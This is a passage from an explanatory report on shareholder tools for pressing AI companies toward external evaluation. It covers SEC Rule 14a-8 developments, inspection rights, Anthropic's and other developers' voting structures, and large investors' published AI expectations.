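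Founder control makes these thresholds harder to reach. If insiders cast 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal, it needs 37.5% of the remaining votes to reach 15%, and 62.5% to reach 25%.

### How the SEC's staff left the process

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter saying the staff would not recommend enforcement against the company for doing so. The letters did not bind the courts, but both sides generally accepted them, which kept disputes cheap.

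Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, issued in February 2025, made exclusion easier. Staff had previously asked whether a proposal raised an issue of broad importance to society. The bulletin told them to ask instead whether the issue was significant to the particular company, and it revived a stricter approach to micromanagement. This favours AI proposals to developers over those to companies that merely use AI. A retailer with a customer-service chatbot can argue that AI safety matters to society but not much to its own business, while the developer of the underlying model would find that harder to argue. Companies made 378 exclusion requests for the 2025 season, up from 269 a year earlier, according to Gibson Dunn. Staff agreed to 69% of those they answered, almost the same share as before, so exclusions rose mainly because companies made more requests.

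On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff stopped judging nearly all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* reports that the staff cited limited resources after that autumn's government shutdown. A company still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder at least 80 days before filing its final proxy materials. If it declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff replied that they would not object, without checking whether the basis was sound.

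Despite their new freedom, companies excluded only 166 proposals in the 2026 season, down from 201, and the share excluded rose only from 25% to 26%. This partly reflects what shareholders filed, since the number of proposals fell by 20% to 640 and nearly half were about corporate governance. Companies tried to exclude only two of the 11 AI proposals. Some companies may also have feared a reaction from investors. ISS, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, had said that in rare cases it might recommend votes against directors whose company excluded a proposal without a clear and compelling reason, but it never did so that season.

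Without a referee at the SEC, some shareholders turned to federal judges. Gibson Dunn lists six companies that faced lawsuits over exclusions:

| Company | Subject of the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Not given | Settled; the company included the proposal |
| PepsiCo | Not given | Settled; the company included the proposal |
| Axon | Political spending | Settled; five years of disclosures in return for no repeat proposals on the subject |
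| Chubb | Recovering climate-related losses from those responsible | Judge refused an injunction |
| UnitedHealth | Effects of its acquisitions on consumers | Judge refused an injunction |
| BJ's Wholesale Club | Deforestation | Judge ordered inclusion for the time being; the shareholder later withdrew the proposal |

The shareholders got something in four of the six cases, but they contested only a small fraction of the season's exclusions, presumably those where their case was strongest. The New York State pension fund, which brought the BJ's case, can afford lawyers, but someone who qualifies under Rule 14a-8 with $2,000 of shares would spend far more on an injunction than the shares are worth.

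On 14 August 2026 SEC staff withdrew from Rule 14a-8 review completely and stopped sending even automatic replies. A company must now send the shareholder a copy of its exclusion notice and explain its grounds, with a lawyer's opinion if it relies on state or foreign law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. Only a court can overrule the company's decision to exclude a proposal.

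### The proposal to rescind the rule

Some observers expected early on that the staff's withdrawal would lead to a larger change. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Advocates Are Fighting the Wrong Battle on Rule 14a-8* (2026) criticised investor groups for asking the SEC to return to normal when a presidential order of December 2025 had already told it to consider revising or rescinding its shareholder-proposal rules. In July 2026 other investor groups, including the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, joined New York's state comptroller in petitioning the SEC to keep Rule 14a-8. On 16 September the SEC proposed to rescind the rule entirely.

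In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC's main reason is that Congress never gave it the power to make such a rule. The law lets the SEC regulate how companies solicit shareholders' votes, but the agency now considers the choice of subjects for the ballot a matter of corporate governance and therefore of state law. The SEC adds that the rule's original justifications have either weakened or not held up in practice, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) says the change is not an attempt to silence shareholders and that he expects states that compete for companies to devise sensible systems.

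Opponents point out that the SEC has claimed this power for more than eighty years. A federal appeals court enforced an early version of the rule against a company in 1947, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the SEC had the authority to make it. The rule's age is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that Congress accepted it.

The SEC's confidence in the states is easier to test, and the early evidence is discouraging for small investors. Delaware law does not require companies to print shareholders' proposals in their proxy materials. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies based there restrict proposals to shareholders who hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes. Companies can also require those shareholders to solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Managers and controlling shareholders propose where to incorporate, and states compete mainly for their favour,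 so few states seem likely to choose a more generous rule than the federal one.

The two sides also disagree about money. The SEC estimates that rescission would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, according to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026). McRitchie, a long-standing filer of shareholder proposals, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit. The two figures imply about 800 proposals a year, close to Gibson Dunn's count for 2025 but a quarter more than its count for 2026. The $49,000 is about a sixth of the lowest estimated price of the most basic AI audit. That amount is trivial for a large AI developer but could matter more to a small company that receives several proposals.

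McRitchie cites a study which found that a company's shares rose by about 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. At any large company, that gain would far exceed the cost. But the study was about shareholder rights rather than AI, and it measured the effect of proposals passing, which no AI proposal has done so far. Ceres, a nonprofit that organises investors on environmental issues, says in its comment letter that shareholders filed 264 requests for reports on sustainability risks between 2002 and 2024, and that 94% of the S&P 500 published such reports by 2025. Disclosure of AI evaluations might spread in the same way. But customers and foreign laws also pushed companies to publish sustainability reports, so Ceres' figures do not measure how much the proposals contributed.

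The opposition includes conservatives as well as environmental groups. Ceres quotes Peter Flaherty, head of the conservative National Legal and Policy Center, warning against preventing owners from settling policy disagreements through the market. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, calls the shareholder proposal process a "pressure-release valve" in *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8*. In its view, diversified investors who cannot simply sell their shares would otherwise have to choose between staying silent and far more expensive fights over directors.

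If the SEC adopts the change, a shareholder could still present a proposal at the shareholder meeting. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (2026) calls these "floor proposals". They depend on state law and on the company's bylaws, which often require notice months ahead. Most shareholders vote before the meeting, so the filer would normally have to prepare its own proxy materials and send them to other shareholders. At a company with millions of shareholders, this would cost much more than submitting a 500-word proposal.

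Threatening to do so has worked at least once. According to Gibson Dunn, BJ's Wholesale Club told Trillium Asset Management that it would exclude a proposal on greenhouse gases. Trillium replied that it would bring that proposal and several others under the company's bylaws and seek votes for them itself. The two then reached a deal without Trillium having to follow through.

A second part of the SEC's plan would weaken that threat. Shareholders who return a company's proxy card can let management vote their shares on matters not listed on the card. Management cannot now use that power against a floor proposal if the filer gives timely notice and sends its own materials to enough shareholders. Under the plan it could, if the proxy statement briefly describes the proposal and the card has a box that shareholders can tick to withhold their consent. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder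 Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) notes that one box would be enough for any number of proposals. A shareholder who overlooked the box would let management vote their shares against a proposal for an AI audit. The contents list of the SEC's full release, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), includes among the alternatives a separate box for each proposal and a default of no consent unless shareholders give it.

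The public comment period ended on 20 November 2026. As of 1 December the SEC had not taken a final vote, though McRitchie expected it might before the 2027 annual meeting season. Many of those meetings have filing deadlines in the last weeks of 2026, so investors who want a vote on external evaluation have to file without knowing whether the company will have to print the proposal. McRitchie wants Congress to press for the current rule to cover proposals already submitted.

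### Votes against directors and public campaigns

An investor can vote against a director without meeting any special holding requirement or getting the company's permission. An investor unhappy with a company's answers about external evaluation would normally vote against the chair of the board committee responsible for AI or risk, then tell the company why. A director who fails to get a majority may still stay on the board. Under Delaware's default rule, an unopposed candidate needs only one vote to win. Most large companies have adopted a stricter policy under which a director without a majority offers to resign, but the rest of the board can refuse the resignation. Large votes against directors are uncommon enough that even 20% or 30% is embarrassing, but a founder with most of the votes can keep the director on the board.

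In a public campaign, an investor asks other shareholders to join in. US rules let the investor publish letters, hold briefings and urge people to vote a certain way without preparing formal proxy materials, as long as the investor does not ask for the power to vote on their behalf. Anyone holding more than $5 million of the shares who does this in writing must file a notice with the SEC. Smaller holders used to file voluntarily, because the notice put their argument on the SEC's public database beside the company's own filings. In January 2026 the SEC's staff began to object to voluntary notices, saying that most seemed mainly intended to generate publicity. Gibson Dunn counted 64 notices by June 2026, down from 211 a year earlier and 357 in 2024. The SEC has since proposed to abolish the notices altogether, as WilmerHale explains. That would remove a free place for small campaigners to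 publish and a public record of what the largest campaigners send to other shareholders.

The most forceful way for an investor to press a company is to nominate rival directors. The challenger has to solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power, and the contest can cost millions of dollars. Ceres predicts more of these contests, and more campaigns against sitting directors, if Rule 14a-8 disappears. That seems plausible for large pension funds, which can vote against a director at no cost. A small investor with a question about AI testing is more likely to give up than to pay for a contest.

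### Inspecting records and going to court

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder can demand to see a company's internal records. The demand must be made in good faith and describe, with reasonable precision, a proper purpose and the records sought. Curiosity about safety is unlikely to be enough. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing has to offer a credible basis for suspecting it, such as an employee's account of a failed outside test that contradicts what the company told the public. If the company refuses, or does not respond within five business days, the shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order it to comply. Shareholders in private Delaware companies have the same right, although employees and investors sometimes sign it away.

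Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Lawmakers defined "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, including board minutes and material given to the board in connection with its decisions. To get anything else, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. Emails between engineers about a test would rarely qualify.

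After this change, a shareholder's access to an evaluator's report depends heavily on whether it went to the board. If directors received it before they approved a release, a shareholder with a proper purpose has a good argument for seeing it. If it stayed with the research staff, or if directors noted it without deciding anything, the shareholder may get nothing. A company could keep reports from its board for this reason, though its directors would then find it harder to show that they had supervised the risk. The company can also insist on confidentiality, so a successful demand may inform only the investor who made it.

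Shareholders often inspect a company's records to prepare for a lawsuit. After Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, shareholders used section 220 to obtain internal documents, then sued the company's directors and officers on its behalf, and the defendants settled in 2025 for $190 million. Claims that directors failed to supervise a risk are among the hardest to win in Delaware, because the shareholder must show bad faith, for instance that the board made no attempt to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignored clear warnings. A board probably wouldn't be liable for commissioning a mediocre external evaluation, but it might be for suppressing an alarming one.

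Investors can also sue under federal securities law if a company deceived them. A false claim that independent experts had tested a model could support such a case, but the investor would have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that the claim was material and that it caused a loss. Statements about taking safety seriously are usually too vague to support one. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of shares, whichever is less. None of these lawsuits gives an investor a straightforward right to an audit, but a settlement can include one.

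### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's federal company law makes it easier for small shareholders to submit proposals than Rule 14a-8 does. A shareholder with C$2,000 of shares, or 1% of the votes, can submit a proposal after holding them for six months, and several shareholders can combine their shares to qualify. The law has no ordinary-business exclusion. A company can leave out a proposal that does not relate significantly to its business, but a request about AI testing would easily meet that standard at a bank that uses AI to approve loans. The support needed to resubmit a proposal is also lower, at 3%, 6% and 10%. If a company refuses a proposal, the shareholder can go to court.

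The UK makes it harder to file a resolution but gives more force to one that passes. Under the Companies Act 2006, a public company must circulate a resolution if the request comes from shareholders with 5% of the votes, or from 100 shareholders whose paid-up capital averages at least £100. Campaigners usually take the second option, since 5% of a large company can cost billions of pounds. They often draft the resolution as a binding instruction to the board, and it then needs 75% of the votes cast to pass. Listed UK companies must also answer shareholders' questions about the business of the annual meeting, unless the answer would reveal confidential information or harm the company's interests. A shareholder in a British bank can therefore expect a reply about who tested its lending model, if the question relates to something on the meeting's agenda. A shareholder in Alphabet, which is incorporated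 in Delaware, cannot rely on these rights to ask about Google DeepMind, even though DeepMind is based in London.

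## Share structures: how many votes outside investors hold at AI developers

A shareholder who gets a proposal about external evaluation onto the ballot still needs other shareholders to vote for it. At Microsoft and Amazon, outside investors hold at least 90% of the votes. At Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold more than half and can defeat any proposal they dislike, so a campaign can at best show the board how many of the other owners disagree with them. The percentage the company publishes after the meeting usually understates this disagreement, sometimes by a lot.

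### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed that October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
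| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their majority. Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce their voting power either, since the new shares split the same 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic tells buyers in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how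 they vote".

The founders' company decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders control the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). An investor who wants to win a vote has to persuade four of them. If no majority of the founders can agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This can happen only if a founder abstains or leaves, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

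*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, so two of the investors best able to understand a technical evaluation can't vote on a proposal that asks for one. Some suppliers that own shares also have contracts giving them rights over financing and payment, though Zinner cautions that this doesn't show they have used those rights to press Anthropic. Class N shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake this way, the 49.9% of votes would be divided among many more shares, and each existing public shareholder would have a smaller say.

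The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can influence external evaluation mainly by choosing directors who care about it. However, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, sits on that committee.

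Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust has chosen four of the seven directors, so one fewer seat would have left it without a majority.

The trust also prevents investors from voting against the directors responsible for AI risk, as they can at other companies. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust fills both of their seats, so public shareholders never vote on either of them. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one director. The founders can now decide who holds every seat that the trust doesn't fill.

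### Public benefit corporation and controlled company

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law therefore clearly allows its board to buy the audit in the earlier example, even though the audit costs the company more than it saves, but does not require the board to do so. An ordinary board could probably buy it too, since US courts rarely second-guess business decisions. When Anthropic launched the trust, it gave as one reason that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to the public.

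Anthropic is also a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one where a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its rules on independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, which would otherwise have to be independent of management. A manager therefore helps choose some of the people who oversee AI testing, though the status doesn't directly affect the testing itself.

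Shareholders would gain votes if the Class F share disappeared, but the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. An investor might therefore have to wait up to three years to vote against a particular director.

### What a voting result means

Independent support is the share of votes in favour once shares held by founders and other insiders are left out. If all the insiders voted against a proposal, the sum is simple:

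independent support = votes in favour ÷ (100% − insiders' votes)

Suppose Anthropic's founders use the Class F share to oppose a proposal for an outside audit. The proposal fails even if every Class A share supports it, because those shares carry only 49.9% of the votes. If it gets 20% of the total vote, about 40% of the Class A votes were in favour. The larger the holding of insiders who oppose a proposal, the more the total understates support among other shareholders.

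Investors report this figure because the official one understates discontent. A board can take 20% to mean that four owners in five are satisfied, but 40% is harder to dismiss, particularly for a company that will want to sell more shares to the same institutions.

The 40% is an estimate, and at Anthropic it is probably too low. It is based on counting all Class A shares as independent, but Lichtenberg reports that the founders each own about 240 million of them, nearly 1.7 billion in total. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares overall. The Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and the fund make up about a third of these, leaving at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders would then own about 15% of Class A and control about 57% of the general vote.

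Turnout also matters because many small shareholders never vote, while the founders presumably will. The table shows what a 20% result would mean as these corrections are added, assuming the founders vote all their shares against the proposal.

| Assumptions | Independent support |
|---|---|
| Only the Class F share counts as an insider's, and everyone votes | 40% |
| The founders' Class A shares count as insiders' too | 47% |
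| In addition, a fifth of the independent votes are not cast | 54% |

An official result of 20% could therefore mean that most independent voters supported the proposal. It could also mean that only 20% did, if the founders had deadlocked and the Class F votes had been divided in the same proportions as the other votes.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened, because US companies publish the totals for each proposal but not how each shareholder voted. Analysts also have to decide whether to exclude only the founders, every director and executive, or employees as well. Each exclusion raises the estimated outside support if the analyst assumes that those people voted no. A shareholder who filed the proposal has a reason to prefer the highest estimate, so the official result and the assumptions are worth checking. Only the official result determines whether a proposal has enough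 support to be submitted again.

### The other developers

The figures below are approximate and assume that everyone votes. The last column shows how much independent support a proposal needs to reach 15%, the level that protects it from exclusion after a second vote.

| Company | Largest insider holding of votes | Independent support needed for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, 79% | 71% |
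| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 61% | 38% |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, 57% | 35% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52% | 31% |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, 9% | 16% |
| Microsoft | Directors and executives, under 1% | 15% |

The figure for SpaceX is the least certain because it predates the company's 2026 merger with Musk's AI company, xAI. Founders' holdings at the other companies change as they sell or give away shares, so investors will need each company's latest proxy statement for current numbers.

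Meta and Alphabet give their founders control through shares with ten votes each. Alphabet also has a class of listed shares with no vote, so a fund that owns only those cannot support a proposal. But Alphabet's two founders share control and might disagree. Sergey Brin has about a quarter of the votes, and if he backed a request for an outside evaluation, it would need only about half of outside investors' votes to pass.

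Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share, so outside investors could pass a proposal there against management's wishes. A low vote at these companies is also better evidence of what outside investors think. If a proposal gets 10% at Microsoft, nearly nine-tenths of the independent votes went against it, and a founder's voting control cannot explain the result. Investors who have no real power at Anthropic can also use their votes at Amazon to ask how it evaluates the Anthropic models it sells to customers.

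Founder control is becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have objected to these structures for years but keep buying the shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms. Either way, an investor who refused such shares on principle would have earned lower returns.

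OpenAI is still private, so its investors cannot file Rule 14a-8 proposals and depend on the rights they negotiated. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025.

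Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so the foundation is less separate from the business than this suggests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Ordinarily, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An investor could ask whether Kolter's committee receives outside evaluators' full reports, and whether it gets them before that decision.

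### Does founder control help or hinder outside checks?

Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that ordinary corporate governance pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, which works badly when a product could seriously harm people who never dealt with the company. Directors who answer to the trust can insist on careful evaluation of a dangerous model even if a competitor releases first. The argument is reasonable, since many shareholders would oppose an audit that delayed a profitable product, and without the trust a hedge fund could threaten to replace directors who ordered one.

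However, the founders can use the same 50.1% to reject a pension fund's request for an independent audit. They can outvote cautious shareholders as well as impatient ones, so outsiders have to trust them to tell the two apart. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

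The founders probably have stronger reasons than money to refuse an external audit. Together the seven of them own about a tenth of Anthropic, so an audit that cost the company $10 million more than it saved would cost them about $1 million in total, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they refuse, it is more likely because they fear leaks or delays, or trust their own staff's judgement more than an outsider's. A founder sincerely committed to safety could have all of these reasons.

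The trust could correct the founders if it had the expertise and the will. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds in late 2026 support this, since they came from global health, central banking, national security and physics. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who founded an AI alignment organisation, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board instead. Outsiders can't read the agreement that governs the trust. Anthropic said at the launch that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but loops found no such provision in the company's charter before the listing and infers that it is in the unpublished agreement.

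Formal control can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him four days later under pressure from employees and investors. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns, so the episode did not test a safety decision. But it showed that investors can influence a company whose board they do not elect, at least when its employees want the same thing.

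## Investor policies: what large funds say they expect

At companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, where outside investors hold most of the votes, a request for external evaluation can pass only if large funds support it. Many of these funds publish voting guidelines, which explain how they expect to vote, and position papers on subjects they raise with companies. More of them now write about AI. They usually want to know who on the board oversees it and what the company discloses about it, but very few ask for testing by outsiders.

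### How many funds mention AI

For *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), Sodali, which advises listed companies on dealing with their shareholders, reviewed the voting guidelines, position papers and engagement practices of 65 major investment managers. It found that 26 had explicit expectations on AI governance and another 15 described AI engagement in their stewardship reports, which leaves 24 with neither.

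The managers broadly agree that they want directors who can oversee AI, a board-endorsed policy on its responsible use, attention to AI in strategy and risk management, and an annual report that explains all this. External evaluation is not on Sodali's list, but the list covers only what the managers have in common, so a few of the 26 may ask for it. Companies still fall short even on the basics. Of the 30 largest FTSE-listed companies, Sodali found that only 13 mentioned AI training for the board and only four discussed whether their directors had relevant skills. Some investors may therefore be leaving harder requests until later.

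Majority Action, an American advocacy group that itself files shareholder proposals, found in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) that none of the 25 largest US asset managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, explicitly mentioned AI in its voting policy. Nor did any of the 25 largest US public pension funds. Sodali found much more, but both surveys can be right, because Sodali also counted position papers and Majority Action covered only American investors. European funds have written more about AI.

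A voting policy that never mentions AI may still cover it in a general passage about overseeing serious risks, but a company can't tell from such a passage whether the fund cares who tested its models. Majority Action blames the omission on narrow readings of fund managers' legal duties, political attacks on environmental and social investing, and the lack of federal AI rules. The SEC's 2025 guidance against tying votes to specific demands probably adds to the largest managers' caution.

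### What six investors ask for

The table compares six investors that have published expectations on AI. Norges Bank's expectations come from *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho. Railpen's come from its voting policy and *Navigating AI* (2026), and Royal London Asset Management's come from its *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations* (2026). Majority Action quotes the AI passages of the other three.

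| Investor | Board oversight | Disclosure | Testing or auditing by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank Investment Management (Norway) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for AI systems and for the company's procedures |
| Legal & General (UK) | Yes | Yes | Companies with high-risk AI should consider it |
| Railpen (UK) | Yes | Yes | Asks about audits, but not who carries them out |
| Royal London Asset Management (UK) | Yes | Yes | No |
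| San Francisco Employees' Retirement System (US) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vermont Pension Investment Commission (US) | Yes | Yes | No |

Only one of the six investors plainly asks for external evaluation. All six have written about AI, so the proportion among all large funds is almost certainly lower.

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its governance chief, Carine Smith Ihenacho, wrote in 2023 that companies should have their AI systems and their procedures for managing AI risk "independently verified and regularly audited". They also want companies to give trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators, enough information to check an AI system. Their call for audits of procedures as well as systems comes close to the whole-company audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

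The policies leave open who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the result. A company could claim to meet the expectation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a limited AAL-1 audit. It might even argue that its internal audit team is independent enough.

Legal & General, which manages £1.2 trillion according to its *Social impact report 2025*, set out softer expectations in October 2023. It says companies exposed to high-risk AI "should consider third-party assessments" to supplement their own, so a company can consider an assessment, decide against it and still comply. Legal & General is firmer about the board, asking companies to name a director or committee accountable for AI and to educate the board about AI risks at least once a year. Majority Action describes both investors as wanting independent assessments and audits, which is accurate for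 Norges Bank but overstates what Legal & General asks for.

Railpen, which invests more than £34 billion for members of British railway pension schemes, turned its expectations into a scoring system in September 2026. The system has 18 questions, 15 of them scored, for a maximum of 80 points. One question, worth five points, is whether the company audits its approach to AI. Railpen lists this question under external engagement, which suggests an outside auditor, but does not specify one in the question. It also does not include the question among the eight it considers core. A company with full marks on everything else would score 75 out of 80, or 94%, and reach the top tier, "Best Practice", without any audit.

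Railpen does use external evaluation in another way, by referring investors to public safety benchmarks run by outsiders, such as Stanford's HELM Safety and a risk index from the Center for AI Safety. Investors can look up a model there without the developer's cooperation, including the model behind a deployer's product if they know which one it is. But the benchmarks evaluate only the model, not the finished product or how the company is run.

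Royal London Asset Management's June 2026 expectations are unusually precise about electricity. The firm expects developers to match all the power their AI uses with carbon-free energy, hour by hour, and to report how efficiently their data centres use water. It asks only that they have a framework for testing AI, which they can run entirely by themselves. It also expects companies to show that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, but they can do so without hiring a certifier, so an investor who wants an outside check has to ask for the certificate.

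San Francisco and Vermont were the first US public pension funds to put AI in their voting policies. Both expect companies to disclose the board's role in AI, but they consider voting against directors only after poor oversight has hurt shareholders. San Francisco says it will generally not base votes on a company's AI oversight or disclosure unless there has been a material incident. A developer could therefore refuse every external evaluation without losing San Francisco's votes for its directors until an incident cost shareholders money, even if its AI had already harmed other people. Railpen has a broader policy and will consider voting against the responsible director where there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance.

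### The proxy advisers

San Francisco's rule closely follows one that Glass Lewis introduced for the 2025 season. Glass Lewis and ISS are the two dominant proxy advisers, firms that advise funds on how to vote. Under its standard policy, Glass Lewis considers opposing directors over AI only if weak oversight has materially harmed shareholders. ISS generally judges shareholder proposals on social issues, including AI, case by case. ISS also rates companies' governance, and Railpen cites its data on which US companies have board oversight of AI and a formal AI policy. Under their usual policies, neither adviser penalises a board merely because no outsider has tested the company's models.

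Mishra notes in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, an article based on ISS research, that many institutional investors want companies to align with the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. These help with questions about fairness or accountability, but an investor can't use them to tell a cursory model test from a serious audit. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026) say in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* that investors also have no common set of indicators for comparing companies, so they often discuss trustworthiness but rarely assess it. This may be one reason so few funds name external evaluation. A fund can easily check whether a board committee exists, but it needs some expertise to judge an evaluator's work.

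Proxy advisers' standard policies may soon matter less. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering its benchmark voting guidelines after the 2026 season and move clients to customised ones. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced proxy advisers with their own AI systems, according to Majority Action. Clients that relied on the Glass Lewis benchmark will have to decide for themselves what to expect of companies on AI. Campaigners can suggest wording on external evaluation to these clients, but they will have to persuade many funds instead of one adviser.

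Majority Action warns that a voting system trained on past votes may struggle with risks that spread beyond one company, and recommends that managers check such systems for bias and errors. Norges Bank uses language models to screen every company in its portfolio, according to Chief Investment Officer's *World’s Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*. A fund that uses AI this way is itself a deployer, so its clients could reasonably ask who has tested the system.

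### Investors acting together

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, set up a coalition on ethical AI in 2022. In the Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), members managing more than $8.5 trillion asked technology companies to adopt and publish ethical principles, strong governance, practical measures to apply the principles, and assessments of AI's impact, especially on human rights. They did not specifically ask for outside testing. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

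The coalition's questions for meetings go further than its public statement. Members can ask for evidence of effective red-teaming, with "external consultants if possible", and for impact assessments that use outside expertise as needed. But members use the questions flexibly, so some companies may never have been asked about outside experts.

Since 2022, 52 of the 76 companies the coalition approached have responded, and 31 have agreed to a meeting. The first figure overstates engagement because it includes companies that only acknowledged a message. Amazon and Alphabet count as having responded, but Microsoft was the only one of the five largest technology companies to engage actively. It shared detailed information and gave investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, were not on the coalition's list.

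Companies outside the core technology industry were generally less willing to talk. Netflix and Spotify did not respond to the investors, though Uber kept talking to them. Some of these companies argued that AI was not a priority because their risks were smaller and the standards were immature. Investors who want to question companies that deploy AI about testing may first have to persuade them that it is relevant to them.

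The coalition's main success is that 19 of the 44 companies it first approached published AI principles within about eighteen months. Some told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or hastened the decision. But there was no comparison group, and companies also faced other pressure to publish. Among 100 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance had followed since 2020, the number with published principles doubled from 15 to 30 between its 2021 assessment and early 2023. The coalition began its outreach only in September 2022, so part of that increase probably had other causes.

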